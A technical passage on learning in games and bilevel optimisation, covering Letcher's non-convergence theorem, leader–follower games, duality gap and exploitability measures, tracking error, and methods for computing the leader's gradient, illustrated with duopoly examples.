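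Letcher defines a measure of progress as a continuous function of the parameters that is bounded below and falls at every step, except where the algorithm has stopped. No such function exists in his game for a reasonable algorithm that keeps the parameters bounded. If one did, its value would fall towards a limit. One more step from any point that the parameters kept returning to could not lower it, so the algorithm would have to stop at that point. A reasonable algorithm can stop only at the origin, which is the strict maximum, so it would have to converge there, and it almost never does.

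The theorem is narrow because its game has no Nash equilibrium for an algorithm to approach unless the players randomise. Every Nash equilibrium of a smooth unconstrained game has ξ = 0, and the only such point in this game is not an equilibrium. Letcher attributes the result more to games without satisfactory outcomes than to the algorithms.

In a second construction, he turned the maximum into a strict minimum, a good outcome, but one that attracts the parameters only from a very small region. For a fixed distribution of starting points, he could make the probability of reaching it as small as he liked. He left open whether such behaviour occurs in GANs or other large systems.

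### The same game with a leader

Letcher did not consider an order of play. The figures below come from solving the follower's problem numerically with A as leader, and are not in his paper. At a = 0, the slope of the follower's loss is b(b⁴ − b² − 1), so its best responses are the two points where b² = (1 + √5)/2, or b ≈ ±1.27. The leader's loss at both points is b⁴/4, or about 0.65.

| Leader's choice a | Follower's best response | Leader's loss F(a) |
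|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 or −1.27 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 1.29 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| 1.2 | 1.29 | 1.41 |

Changing the signs of both choices leaves both losses the same, so F(−a) = F(a), and F rises on both sides of zero. The game with a leader therefore has a solution, at a = 0. F has a kink there, because its slope jumps from about −1.56 to 1.56 as the follower's choice switches from −1.27 to 1.27.

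This does not contradict Letcher's theorem, because ξ is not zero at the solution. If the follower's choice were fixed at 1.27, the leader would do best to move to about −1.3, lowering its loss from 0.65 to about −1.72. But after the follower responded, the leader's loss would be about 1.64. Staying at zero is best for the leader only if it accounts for the follower's response and its own choice is binding. An algorithm that stopped at this solution would be unreasonable under Letcher's definition, which uses each player's gradient with the other player's choice held fixed.

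The follower must also find its true best response. At a = 0.5, L_B has a second, local minimum near b = −1.12, and a follower that takes small gradient steps could get stuck there after the leader crosses zero from the left. The leader's loss would then be about −0.38 instead of 1.06.

Each player would rather follow than lead in this game. At the solution, the follower's loss is about −0.76, far below the leader's. The game is the same from both sides after a change of variables, so B's loss would be 0.65 if it led.

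Letcher's zero-sum example has a similar solution that can be worked out by hand. Its losses are

L_A = ab − a²/2 + b²/2 + a⁴/4 − b⁴/4 = −L_B,

and he proved that the same existing methods almost surely fail to converge in it when their steps are small enough. With A as leader, the follower answers a = 0 with 1 or −1, and the leader's loss is 1/4. Any other choice gives the leader a higher loss, so a = 0 is again the solution, and it is again at a kink.

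### Functions that are zero only at a Nash equilibrium

Without an order of play, one can still ask how much each player would gain by switching to a best response. In a zero-sum game, the total of these gains is the duality gap:

DG(θ_A, θ_B) = max over θ_B′ of L_A(θ_A, θ_B′) − min over θ_A′ of L_A(θ_A′, θ_B)

The gap is A's reduced loss as leader, F(θ_A), minus the lowest loss A could achieve if it were free to respond to B. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

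The same idea works for general-sum games. Write V for the sum of the two players' possible gains:

V(θ_A, θ_B) = [L_A(θ_A, θ_B) − min over θ_A′ of L_A(θ_A′, θ_B)] + [L_B(θ_A, θ_B) − min over θ_B′ of L_B(θ_A, θ_B′)]

Nikaido and Isoda introduced the underlying function in 1955. It compares the current choices with any proposed alternatives, and V is its largest value over all alternatives. A measure of this kind is also called exploitability, a term traditionally used only for two-player zero-sum games.

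In the duopoly, each firm's possible gain is the squared distance between its output and its best response, so

V = (a − (1 − b)/2)² + (b − (1 − a)/2)².

V is zero at the Nash equilibrium but 1/64 at the Stackelberg equilibrium, where only A would want to change its output. Because V is not zero at the leader's best choice, it is the wrong measure for a game with a leader. If each firm produces 1/4, V is 1/32, the sum of what each would gain by switching alone. Marrinan and colleagues stress that this differs from what the firms would gain if both switched. Either firm could lower its loss from −0.125 to −0.141 by switching to 3/8 alone, but if both did so, the price would fall to 1/4 and each loss would rise to −0.094.

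V is sensible even in Letcher's game. At the strict maximum, each player could lower its loss from 0 to about −0.76 by moving alone, so V is about 1.5. V is also positive everywhere else, because the game has no Nash equilibrium. The claim that no single function can be used to check progress is false if read literally, since V is defined for every game in which best responses exist.

### What these functions cost

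V can be hard to compute because it needs a best response from every player, which means globally minimising each player's loss over that player's own parameters. This is easy in small finite games, where each player only has to compare its actions one by one, but not for neural networks. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, describe the exact duality gap as NP-hard to compute, since it involves the extremes of non-convex functions.

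In practice researchers estimate the gap. They copy both networks, train each copy for a while against the frozen opponent, and record how much it gains. If either copy falls short of a best response, the estimate is too low. Sidheekh and colleagues noted that where both gradients are zero, the copies do not move, so the estimate is zero whether or not the point is an equilibrium. At the origin of Letcher's game, the estimate would be 0 instead of 1.5. Their remedy, which they tested on GANs, is to add a little noise to each copy's parameters before training it, so that it can escape from a point that is not a minimum.

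Other substitutes give up some accuracy for speed. *Game Theoretic Optimization via Gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda Function* (2019) replaces each best response with a single gradient step. For small enough steps, the resulting function is zero exactly where ξ is zero, so it would also be zero at the strict maximum. *ApproxED* (2023) trains additional functions to predict the best responses. Training adjusts these functions to raise the estimated exploitability and the players' strategies to lower it. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the accuracy of the predictions.

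V can be hard to minimise even when it can be computed. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes exploitability as the standard metric for approximate equilibria, but one that is neither convex nor differentiable. Finding a Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-hard in finite games that are general-sum or have more than two players. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving all of them. A procedure that always brought exploitability to zero in polynomial time would give us a method for every problem in the class.

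Marrinan and colleagues avoid some of these problems by subtracting a penalty for alternatives far from the current choices, which makes V differentiable. If each player's loss is convex in that player's own choice, their method converges to a stationary point of the modified function, but a further condition is needed to make that point a Nash equilibrium.

### Why ordinary learning need not lower them

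The duality gap can rise even while an algorithm is converging. In the bilinear game with both choices limited to [−1, 1], the gap is |a| + |b|. An extragradient step with α = 0.1 moves the players from (0.5, 0) to (0.495, 0.05). The squared distance from the equilibrium falls from 0.25 to about 0.248, but the gap rises from 0.5 to 0.545. With ordinary simultaneous steps, the gap also rises and falls within each lap around the equilibrium, and it grows from one lap to the next.

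Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022) ran into this problem in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* when they tried to prove how fast extragradient converges. Several standard measures, including the gap function, did not fall at every step, but they found that the tangent residual does. It is the length of ξ when there are no constraints, and otherwise leaves out any part of the movement that the constraints block.

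Their proof covers monotone games, in which (ξ(θ) − ξ(θ′)) · (θ − θ′) is never negative for any two points θ and θ′. These include zero-sum games whose common loss is convex in A's choice and concave in B's. In monotone games, there is a single function that is easy to compute and never rises under extragradient. Letcher notes that the length of ξ similarly falls under plain gradient descent with small steps in strictly convex games.

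Outside these classes, a small gradient is weak evidence of success. Letcher and colleagues give an example in which both players share the loss −κ(a² + b²)/2, where κ is a large positive number. The gradient ξ is zero only at the origin, which is the worst point for both players. Consensus optimisation, which adds a term that shrinks the gradient, can converge there.

### The claim that survives

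Some general games have a single function to watch. Potential games have φ, and monotone games have the tangent residual if the players use the extragradient method. Where best responses exist, V identifies a Nash equilibrium in any game. For non-convex games outside the special classes, however, no known function is easy to compute, zero only at a Nash equilibrium and guaranteed to fall under ordinary gradient learning. In Letcher's game, no continuous function bounded below falls along the path of even one reasonable algorithm that keeps the parameters bounded, so the last property can be unattainable however much computation is allowed. Choosing a leader avoids the problem by changing the goal from a Nash equilibrium to a minimum of F. Evaluating F requires a best response only from the follower.

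## What the leader's loss shows about progress

If the follower always plays its best response, gradient descent's guarantee for a single loss also applies to F. This is the basis for the claim by Rajeswaran and colleagues that the leader's loss "can be used to track progress". In practice the follower is usually still learning, so the leader's loss during training is not F.

### The descent guarantee

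Suppose the gradient of F is Lipschitz with constant K, meaning that it changes by at most K per unit of distance. Let g be the gradient at the leader's current choice θ_A, and let the leader move to θ_A − αg. At an intermediate point θ_A − sg, the leader has covered a distance of s‖g‖, so the gradient there differs from g by at most Ks‖g‖. F is therefore falling at a rate of at least (1 − Ks)‖g‖² per unit of s. Adding up these rates from s = 0 to s = α gives

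F(θ_A − αg) ≤ F(θ_A) − α(1 − αK/2)‖g‖².

This is the same inequality as for a single loss, and it guarantees a fall only if the step size α is less than 2/K. The guaranteed fall is largest at α = 1/K, where it equals ‖g‖²/(2K).

Now add up the falls over T steps. If F never goes below some value F_min, the total fall cannot exceed F(start) − F_min. Writing g₀, g₁ and so on for the successive gradients,

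‖g₀‖² + … + ‖g_{T−1}‖² ≤ (F(start) − F_min) / (α(1 − αK/2)).

The right-hand side does not depend on T, so the gradients must shrink towards zero as T grows. The smallest squared gradient in the first T steps is at most the right-hand side divided by T. Without a lower bound, F could keep falling forever at a constant slope. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the Lipschitz gradient and the lower bound as a standard pair of assumptions for non-convex losses.

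In a game, K depends on the follower as well as the leader. *Sharper Analysis of Single-Loop Methods for Bilevel Optimization* (2026) gives a value of K that is large enough when the follower's loss is strongly convex with minimum curvature μ. If all the other constants in the formula equal 1, then K = (1 + 1/μ)³. Reducing μ from 1 to 0.1 then raises K from 8 to 1,331 and lowers the limit on the step size from 0.25 to about 0.0015. The limit is lower because when the follower's loss is flatter, a small move by the leader can shift the follower's best response a long way. The formula covers the worst case, so larger steps may work in a particular game.

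### A descent run in the duopoly

In the duopoly, the slope of F is a − 1/2, which changes by 1 per unit of a, so K = 1. The run below starts at the Nash equilibrium, a = 1/3, with α = 0.5, and firm B plays its best response throughout. Each step halves the distance between a and 1/2.

| Step | A's output a | A's loss F(a) | B's loss | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3333 | −0.1111 | −0.1111 | −0.2222 |
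| 1 | 0.4167 | −0.1215 | −0.0851 | −0.2066 |
| 2 | 0.4583 | −0.1241 | −0.0734 | −0.1975 |
| 3 | 0.4792 | −0.1248 | −0.0678 | −0.1926 |
| Limit | 0.5 | −0.1250 | −0.0625 | −0.1875 |

At the start the slope is −1/6, so the guaranteed fall is 0.375 × 1/36, or about 0.0104. F falls by exactly this amount in the first step, because the guarantee is exact for a quadratic function with the same curvature everywhere. With α = 2, the leader would alternate between 1/3 and 2/3 and F would never change. With any larger α, F would rise at every step.

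B's loss rises throughout the run, and so does the sum of the two losses. In the version of the game where the firms choose prices, the follower also gains when the leader moves from its Nash choice to its Stackelberg choice. A falling F therefore shows that the leader is doing better, but not whether the follower is gaining or losing.

### Why F may rise briefly in neural networks

Neural networks often train successfully with steps that are too large for the guarantee. In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) study sharpness, the loss's largest curvature in any direction at the current parameters, which acts as a local version of K. During training, the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/α and then hovers there, while the loss keeps falling overall but not at every step. In one of their runs, the sharpness for a small image classifier trained with a step size of 0.02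 reached 2/α = 100 after about 2,200 steps.

Their explanation is that beyond the limit, the parameters start to swing back and forth along the most sharply curved direction. As the swings grow, they push the parameters towards a region of lower curvature, where the swings die down. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that standard networks trained on a common image dataset entered this regime at every reasonable step size.

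These experiments had one loss and no follower, but a neural network acting as leader may well behave the same way. If it does, a brief rise in F is weak evidence that something has gone wrong, and the trend over many steps is more informative.

### A follower that lags behind

A larger problem is that the loss recorded during training may not be F. Rajeswaran and colleagues give the quantity to track as L_A(θ_A, θ_B), which uses the follower's current parameters, but the descent guarantee is for L_A(θ_A, θ_B*(θ_A)). The two agree only if the follower plays its best response.

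Suppose A produces its Stackelberg quantity, 1/2, but B has only just entered the market and still produces nothing. The price is 1/2 and A's observed loss is −0.25, which looks twice as good as the −0.125 it gets at the Stackelberg optimum. As B raises its output to 1/4, A's loss worsens to −0.125, even though A's quantity was optimal from the start. The observed loss can also look worse than at the optimum. If B starts by producing 1/2, the price and A's loss are both zero, and the loss improves as B cuts back.

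In a zero-sum game, any error in the observed loss makes the leader look better than it is. F is here the maximum of the leader's loss over all the follower's choices, so the observed loss can never exceed it. A leader that seems to be winning may only be facing a follower that has not yet learned to respond.

### Bounding the error

Suppose L_A changes by at most M per unit of change in θ_B. Then

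|L_A(θ_A, θ_B) − F(θ_A)| ≤ M‖θ_B − θ_B*(θ_A)‖.

The distance on the right, often called the tracking error, is unknown during training because θ_B* is unknown. But if L_B is μ-strongly convex in θ_B, the follower's own gradient gives a bound on it. The gradient is zero at the best response, and at a distance d from it the gradient has a length of at least μd. Therefore

‖θ_B − θ_B*(θ_A)‖ ≤ ‖∂L_B/∂θ_B‖ / μ,

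and the error in the leader's loss is at most M/μ times the length of the follower's gradient.

For the lagging follower above, both bounds are exact. With a = 1/2, A's loss changes by 0.5 per unit of b, so M = 0.5. B's loss has a second derivative of 2 and a slope of −0.5 at b = 0, so B is 0.5/2 = 0.25 from its best response. The bound on the error is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, which equals the actual difference between −0.25 and −0.125.

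Strong convexity is sufficient for a bound of this kind but not necessary. *Set Smoothness Unlocks Clarke Hyper-stationarity in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Li and So, 2025) assumes instead that the follower's distance from its nearest best response is at most some constant τ times the length of its gradient. This allows the follower to have several best responses, but the error is then measured relative to the leader's loss at the nearest one.

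For a neural network, researchers rarely know μ or τ, and without such a constant a small gradient is weak evidence that the follower is near its best response. If L_B = (b − a)⁴/4, for example, a follower at a distance of 0.1 from its best response has a gradient of only 0.001. The follower may also be stuck at the wrong minimum. When this happens in Letcher's game, the follower's gradient is zero but the leader's observed loss is far below F.

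### Measures that include the follower's error

A lagging follower can also make F itself rise, because a leader that computes its gradient from the follower's current parameters steps in the wrong direction. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) gives a version of the descent inequality for this case. If the leader steps along −d instead of −∇F, and α is at most 1/(2K), then the change in F is at most

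−(α/2)‖∇F‖² − (α/4)‖d‖² + (α/2)‖∇F − d‖².

The leader's loss F is certain to fall if the error in the direction, ‖∇F − d‖, is smaller than the norm of the gradient, ‖∇F‖. Near a minimum the gradient is small, so even a slight lag can make F rise.

The duopoly shows this when both firms learn at once. Both start again from a = 1/2 and b = 0 and take steps of size 0.2. B follows the slope of its own loss. A estimates the slope of F as 1.5a + b − 1, where b is B's current output. This estimate equals the true slope, a − 1/2, when B is best responding. The last column of the table adds half of B's squared tracking error to F.

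| Step | a | b | Observed loss L_A | F(a) | F plus half the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2500 | −0.1250 | −0.0938 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | −0.1925 | −0.1238 | −0.1159 |
| 2 | 0.565 | 0.15 | −0.1610 | −0.1229 | −0.1206 |
| 5 | 0.554 | 0.204 | −0.1343 | −0.1236 | −0.1234 |
| 10 | 0.526 | 0.230 | −0.1285 | −0.1247 | −0.1246 |

A's observed loss rises at every step, although the firms are converging to the Stackelberg equilibrium. F rises for the first three steps, because A mistakes B's low output for a reason to expand, and then falls. The combined measure falls at every step. Its minimum is −0.125, which it reaches only when a = 1/2 and B is best responding. With these step sizes, every step removes at least a quarter of the remaining gap, wherever the firms start.

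Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Single-Timescale Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, arrived at the same measure by first trying F alone. In their analysis, where both players move continuously, F changes at a rate of at most

−(α/2)‖∇F‖² + (αC²/2)‖θ_B − θ_B*‖²,

where α is now the leader's speed and C is the most that the leader's estimated gradient changes per unit of tracking error. The second term can outweigh the first. Adding half the squared tracking error to F brings in a new negative term, because the follower is moving towards its best response. The sum then falls continuously as long as the leader is slow enough relative to the follower. Their follower also gets a correction that shifts it in advance to where its best response is heading. Functions that fall along every path of a system in this way are called Lyapunov functions, and they are the usual tool for proving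 convergence when both players learn together.

Chen, Sun and Yin (2021), in *Tighter Analysis of Alternating Stochastic Gradient Method for Stochastic Nested Problems*, removed the correction and weighted the squared error differently. They found that a single ordinary follower step per leader step can be enough, even when both players learn from random samples. Averaged over the sampling, the mean squared gradient of F across T leader steps and the follower's final squared error both shrink in proportion to 1/√T.

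Researchers disagree about how much faster the follower has to be. Rajeswaran and colleagues say it must learn "very quickly". Chen, Sun and Yin shrink both step sizes at the same rate, which keeps their ratio fixed. *On the Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with Approximate Implicit Differentiation* (2026) requires the leader's step size to become vanishingly small compared with the follower's. In its analysis, each follower step of size β multiplies the old tracking error by at most 1 − μβ/2. The leader's latest move then adds at most L/μ times the distance moved, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the follower's gradient, and sampling noise adds a further term. Without noise, if the leader moves a distance v at every step, the bound on the tracking error settles at 2Lv/(βμ²), so halving μ quadruples the bound.

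*Continuous-Time Analysis for Minimax and Bilevel Problems* (Lee, Kwon and Kwon, 2026) calculates follower speeds that are sufficient for progress. For min-max problems, its measure of progress is F plus half the difference between F and the observed loss. This measure falls if the follower moves at least 1.25(C/μ)² times as fast as the leader, where C is the most that the leader's gradient changes per unit of the follower's movement. If C = 1 and μ = 0.1, a follower 125 times as fast as the leader is enough, though slower followers may also work.

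For general-sum games, the measure replaces F with an approximation that adds a penalty when the follower is not best responding. The predicted speeds were tested on data cleaning, where the leader weights the training examples, some of which are mislabelled, and the follower fits a classifier to the weighted data. Reducing from 0.05 to 0.02 the term that keeps the follower's loss curved should raise the required speed by a factor of 6.25. In the experiments, it rose by a factor of 5.8 to 6.0.

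None of these measures is practical to monitor during training, because they all contain F or the follower's exact best response. Anyone who could compute them could compute F directly. But they show that the observed loss can worsen while training converges.

### What a falling F leaves unknown

Even an exact value of F does not show how far the leader is from the optimum. The duality gap is zero at a Nash equilibrium, but the value of F at the solution is generally not known in advance. In the duopoly, −0.124 is clearly close to optimal only because the minimum is known to be −0.125. Some losses have an obvious lower limit, such as zero for a squared error, but the best achievable F may be well above that limit.

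The gradient can fill this gap for some functions. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) describes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires

‖∇F‖² ≥ 2r(F − F_min)

for some positive constant r, where F_min is now the exact minimum. The distance to the optimum is then at most ‖∇F‖²/(2r). The duopoly satisfies the condition with r = 1. At step 2 of the first run the slope is −1/24, which gives a bound of 0.00087, exactly the remaining gap. Some non-convex functions also satisfy the condition, but it implies that every stationary point is a global minimum, and this is rarely possible to check for F.

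Without such a condition, the leader may stop at a stationary point that is not the best one. In the earlier game with F(a) = g(a), let g(a) = a⁴ − 2a² + 0.5a. A leader that starts at a = 0.5 and takes small steps will approach a = 0.93. F falls steadily from −0.19 to −0.52 and levels off as its gradient goes to zero, and this can happen even if the follower plays its exact best response throughout. The global minimum is −1.51, at a = −1.06, but it can't be detected from the recorded losses. Chen, Li and So describe global optimality as generally intractable in bilevel problems, which is why most methods aim only for a stationary point.

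When the leader estimates its gradient from random samples, F falls only on average, and only while the gradient is large enough. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) shows that the expected change in F combines a fall proportional to α‖∇F‖² with a possible rise proportional to α² times the noise variance. With a constant step size, F therefore tends to level off above its minimum. Suppose A's estimates of its slope in the duopoly have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and B best responds. In the long run, F averages about −0.1233 with α = 0.5 and about −0.1249 with α = 0.05. A flat curve may therefore mean only that the step size is too large for the noise, which the leader can check by reducing it.

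Estimating F from a sample adds error. If the leader's loss varies between examples with a standard deviation of 1, an average over 10,000 examples has a standard error of 0.01, which is most of the 0.014 that A gains in the duopoly by moving from the Nash to the Stackelberg quantity. Using the same examples at every checkpoint cancels much of the error when comparing one checkpoint with the next.

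### Measuring F during training

A practical way to estimate F is to pause at regular checkpoints and give the follower time to catch up:

1. Freeze the leader's parameters and make a copy of the follower.
2. Train the copy on its own loss until its gradient is small and the leader's loss stops changing.
3. Evaluate the leader's loss against the copy, on data that neither player has trained on.
4. Report this loss together with the length of the copy's gradient and, if an estimate of M/μ is available, the resulting error bound.
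5. Discard the copy and resume training with the original follower, so that the measurement does not affect the run.

Suppose the checkpoint comes when a = 1/2 and b = 0. Before retraining, the observed loss is −0.25 and the error bound is 0.125. After ten follower steps of size 0.2, B is about 0.0015 from its best response and its gradient has a length of about 0.003. The leader's loss is now −0.1258, with an error bound of 0.0008.

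*Beyond backpropagation* (Zucchet and Sacramento, 2022) describes tuning a learning algorithm's settings as a bilevel problem in which the follower fits the training data and the leader minimises the loss on a held-out set. Because the leader is effectively training on the held-out set, its loss there will tend to be lower than its loss on new data. A fair estimate needs a third set that neither player has used.

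Retraining also cannot guarantee that the copy finds its best response. Zucchet and Sacramento allow the follower's answer to be any local minimiser of its loss, so a copy that starts from the current follower may settle at a local minimiser that is not the best response and give the wrong value for F. Training several copies from different starting points is a partial check. The copy with the lowest follower loss is the best candidate for the best response, even if another copy gives the leader a better result.

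A report that claims training has reached an approximate equilibrium also needs to give the size of the leader's gradient. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Niu, Wang and Ziani, 2025) defines an ε-stationary Stackelberg equilibrium by two conditions: each follower's loss is within ε of the lowest it could achieve by changing its own choice, and the leader's gradient has a length of at most ε. A flat leader's loss does not show that either condition holds.

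## Computing the leader's gradient, and what is lost by shortening it

To descend F, the leader needs its gradient. A change in θ_A affects the leader's loss directly, with the follower's choice held fixed, and also indirectly, because the follower changes its answer. By the chain rule,

∇F = ∂L_A/∂θ_A + Sᵀ ∂L_A/∂θ_B,

with both partial derivatives taken at the follower's best response. The matrix S = dθ_B*/dθ_A is the follower's sensitivity, the rate at which each of its parameters changes as the leader's parameters change. The product Sᵀ ∂L_A/∂θ_B is the indirect term.

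### The follower's sensitivity

The leader can find S without a formula for the best response. If the follower has no constraints, its gradient is zero at the best response:

∂L_B/∂θ_B (θ_A, θ_B*(θ_A)) = 0.

This holds for every θ_A, so the total derivative of the left-hand side with respect to θ_A is also zero. Let H be the follower's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L_B with respect to θ_B. Let M contain the mixed second derivatives, which measure how the follower's gradient changes with θ_A. Then M + HS = 0, and if H is invertible,

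S = −H⁻¹M

∇F = ∂L_A/∂θ_A − MᵀH⁻¹ ∂L_A/∂θ_B.

The implicit function theorem justifies this step. It guarantees that if H is invertible at a point, exactly one smooth function describes the follower's solution nearby.

In the duopoly, H = 2 and M = 1, so S = −1/2, which is the slope of b*(a). The direct term is −(1 − 2a − b), which equals −(1 − 3a)/2 when b = (1 − a)/2. A's loss rises by a for each unit that B adds, so the indirect term is aS = −a/2. The sum is a − 1/2, which matches the slope of F found earlier by substitution.

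Zucchet and Sacramento use L_B = b⁴ − ab² to show how the formula fails when H is not invertible. This loss has one minimum, at b = 0, when a is below zero, and two, at b = ±√(a/2), when a is above zero. The branches meet at a = 0, where H is zero. The upper branch's sensitivity to a is 1/(2√(2a)), which is 3.5 at a = 0.01 and 35 at a = 0.0001. A leader near this point would get a very large and rapidly changing gradient.

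### Implicit differentiation with a linear solve

For a follower with a million parameters, H has 10¹² entries, which would take up four terabytes at four bytes each. The leader can avoid both storing and inverting H, because it only needs the vector v that solves Hv = ∂L_A/∂θ_B. Iterative solvers such as conjugate gradients use only products of H with a vector, and each product costs a small multiple of one gradient evaluation. The procedure is:

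1. Hold θ_A fixed and train the follower until its gradient is close to zero.
2. Compute ∂L_A/∂θ_A and ∂L_A/∂θ_B at that point.
3. Solve Hv = ∂L_A/∂θ_B approximately.
4. Move the leader against ∂L_A/∂θ_A − Mᵀv.

One linear solve is enough however many parameters the leader has, and memory use does not grow with the number of follower steps. Errors come from stopping the follower or the solver early. In the duopoly, the error from stopping the follower early is exactly b − b*(a). If the follower's loss has a minimum curvature of μ, stopping the solver with a residual of length r leaves v off by at most r/μ. Both errors therefore tend to be larger when the follower's loss is flat.

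Constraints on the follower add unknowns to the linear system. In *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems*, Nolasco, King and Vassiliadis (2025) differentiate the follower's optimality conditions together with its binding constraints. Solving the resulting system shows how the follower's choice and its multipliers change with the leader's choice. Each multiplier measures how much the follower would gain if the corresponding constraint were relaxed. The method requires every binding constraint to have a positive multiplier.

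Suppose firm B in the duopoly can produce at most 0.2. For a below 0.6, B would produce more if it could, so its output stays at 0.2 and its sensitivity is zero. For a above 0.6, the limit no longer matters and the sensitivity is −1/2. At a = 0.6 the slope of F drops from 0.4 to 0.1, so F has no gradient there. The positive-multiplier condition excludes this case, because B is at its limit but would not use more capacity.

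Nolasco and colleagues also handle followers with linear losses, by adding about 10⁻⁶ times the square of the follower's choice to its loss. The leader's gradient then exists, but it may not be useful. If L_B = −ab and b must lie between 0 and 1, B's best choice jumps from 0 to 1 as a crosses zero. The extra term replaces the jump with a ramp of slope 500,000, and outside the ramp the leader's gradient carries no information about the jump.

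### Differentiating through the follower's training

The leader can differentiate through the follower's training instead of using the optimality condition, a method called unrolling. The follower takes k gradient steps from its current parameters, and the leader differentiates L_A(θ_A, θ_B after k steps) with respect to θ_A, including the effect of θ_A on each step. This avoids solving a linear system, but standard backpropagation has to store every intermediate set of parameters and go through them in reverse, which Zucchet and Sacramento identify as the method's main limitation. With a million four-byte parameters and 1,000 steps, the stored parameters alone take up 4 gigabytes.

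Stopping after k steps also biases the gradient. In the duopoly with follower steps of size 0.2, the leader computes a sensitivity of −(1 − 0.6ᵏ)/2 instead of −1/2. The table shows where the leader settles if B keeps its parameters between leader steps and has time to converge.

| Follower steps in the gradient | Share of the true sensitivity | Leader settles at a | F(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.333 | −0.1111 |
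| 1 | 40% | 0.385 | −0.1183 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.424 | −0.1221 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.481 | −0.1248 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.498 | −0.1250 |

The leader ends at the Nash equilibrium with no steps and approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium as the number of steps increases. If the follower's loss were flatter, reaching the same accuracy would take more steps.

The one-step case corresponds to learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Fiez and colleagues note that LOLA replaces the inverse Hessian in the full formula with the follower's learning rate, and that it can stop at points that are neither Nash nor Stackelberg equilibria. In the duopoly, 0.385 is one such point.

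### Penalties that use first derivatives only

A third method avoids second derivatives altogether. It lets the leader choose both sets of parameters, but charges it for any choice of θ_B that is not the follower's best. With a penalty weight λ, the function to minimise is

L_A(θ_A, θ_B) + λ[L_B(θ_A, θ_B) − L_B(θ_A, θ_B*(θ_A))].

Let z be the follower's best response and y the θ_B that minimises this penalised loss. The leader's gradient is then approximately

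∂L_A/∂θ_A(θ_A, y) + λ[∂L_B/∂θ_A(θ_A, y) − ∂L_B/∂θ_A(θ_A, z)].

The penalty keeps y close to z, but the leader's loss displaces y from z by about −H⁻¹(∂L_A/∂θ_B)/λ. The difference in brackets is roughly Mᵀ times this displacement, so multiplying the difference by λ gives the indirect term.

In the duopoly at a = 1/2 with λ = 10, z is 0.25 and y is 0.225. Since ∂L_B/∂a = b, the penalty contributes 10 × (0.225 − 0.25) = −0.25, which is exactly the indirect term. The direct term is 0.225 instead of 0.25 because the leader evaluates it at y rather than z. The total is −0.025, although the true slope is zero. With λ = 100, the total is −0.0025.

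A larger λ also magnifies errors in the two inner minimisations. At λ = 100, an error of 0.001 in z shifts the estimated slope by 0.1. The leader must therefore solve for y and z more accurately as it raises λ, which offsets some of the computation saved by avoiding second derivatives. For a single follower, Niu and colleagues report that the number of iterations needed to reduce the leader's gradient to length ε has fallen from about ε⁻⁴ in a 2022 method to about ε⁻² in a 2025 one.

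### Several followers

When several followers respond to one leader, they also respond to each other. *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the followers reach a Nash equilibrium among themselves, and differentiates all their optimality conditions together. Without constraints, the formula S = −H⁻¹M still holds, but H now contains the derivatives of each follower's gradient with respect to every follower's choice.

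If a third firm, C, joins the duopoly, the price becomes 1 − a − b − c, and both B and C respond to A. The matrix H has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Each follower produces (1 − a)/3, so it cuts its output by 1/3 of any increase in a. The indirect term is therefore −2a/3, and the leader's best output is again 1/2. If A ignored the interaction between B and C and used only the diagonal of H, it would expect each of them to cut output by 1/2 of any increase in a, leaving the price unchanged.

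Wang and colleagues' method requires a unique equilibrium and an invertible joint matrix. They extend it to followers who reach one of several equilibria at random by correcting for how the leader's choice changes the probability of each equilibrium. In tests on subsidies, security planning and cyber insurance, the leader earned more with their method than with existing ones.

Niu and colleagues (2025) instead extend the penalty method to k followers. At each step, the algorithm:

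1. approximates the followers' equilibrium z for the leader's current choice;
2. finds y by minimising the leader's loss plus λ times each follower's excess loss, holding the other followers at z;
3. moves the leader using the difference between first derivatives at y and z;
4. raises λ.

The bound on the number of gradient evaluations is proportional to k²ε^(−6−α), for any small positive α, so halving ε multiplies it by at least 64. Nearly all of these evaluations go into approximating z.

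The leader's update in this algorithm can be wrong when the followers affect one another, though not when there is only one follower. The update differentiates each follower's penalty while holding the other followers' equilibrium choices fixed, although those choices depend on a. In the three-firm market, the update gives an indirect term of −a instead of −2a/3, however large λ is, which is the same error as using only the diagonal of H. With a large λ, this drives the leader towards a = 1, where the price is zero and A earns nothing. Adding a² to each follower's loss makes the market satisfy the paper's assumptions without changing the followers' behaviour or the update. Correcting the error would require the joint sensitivity, which the method was designed to avoid.

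### Why the indirect term vanishes in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game L_B = −L_A, so ∂L_A/∂θ_B = −∂L_B/∂θ_B. If the follower has no constraints, this gradient is zero at its best response, so the indirect term is also zero, whatever the sensitivity. Economists call such results envelope theorems, and Danskin's theorem is the version for min-max problems. The same argument applies if the players have identical losses.

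For example, take the bilinear game from earlier and make large choices costly for B:

L_A = ab − b²/2 = −L_B.

B's best response is b = a, so F(a) = a²/2 and its slope is a. The direct term is b, which also equals a at the best response. B moves as far as A does, but B's best response maximises A's loss over b, so a small change in b has no first-order effect on that loss.
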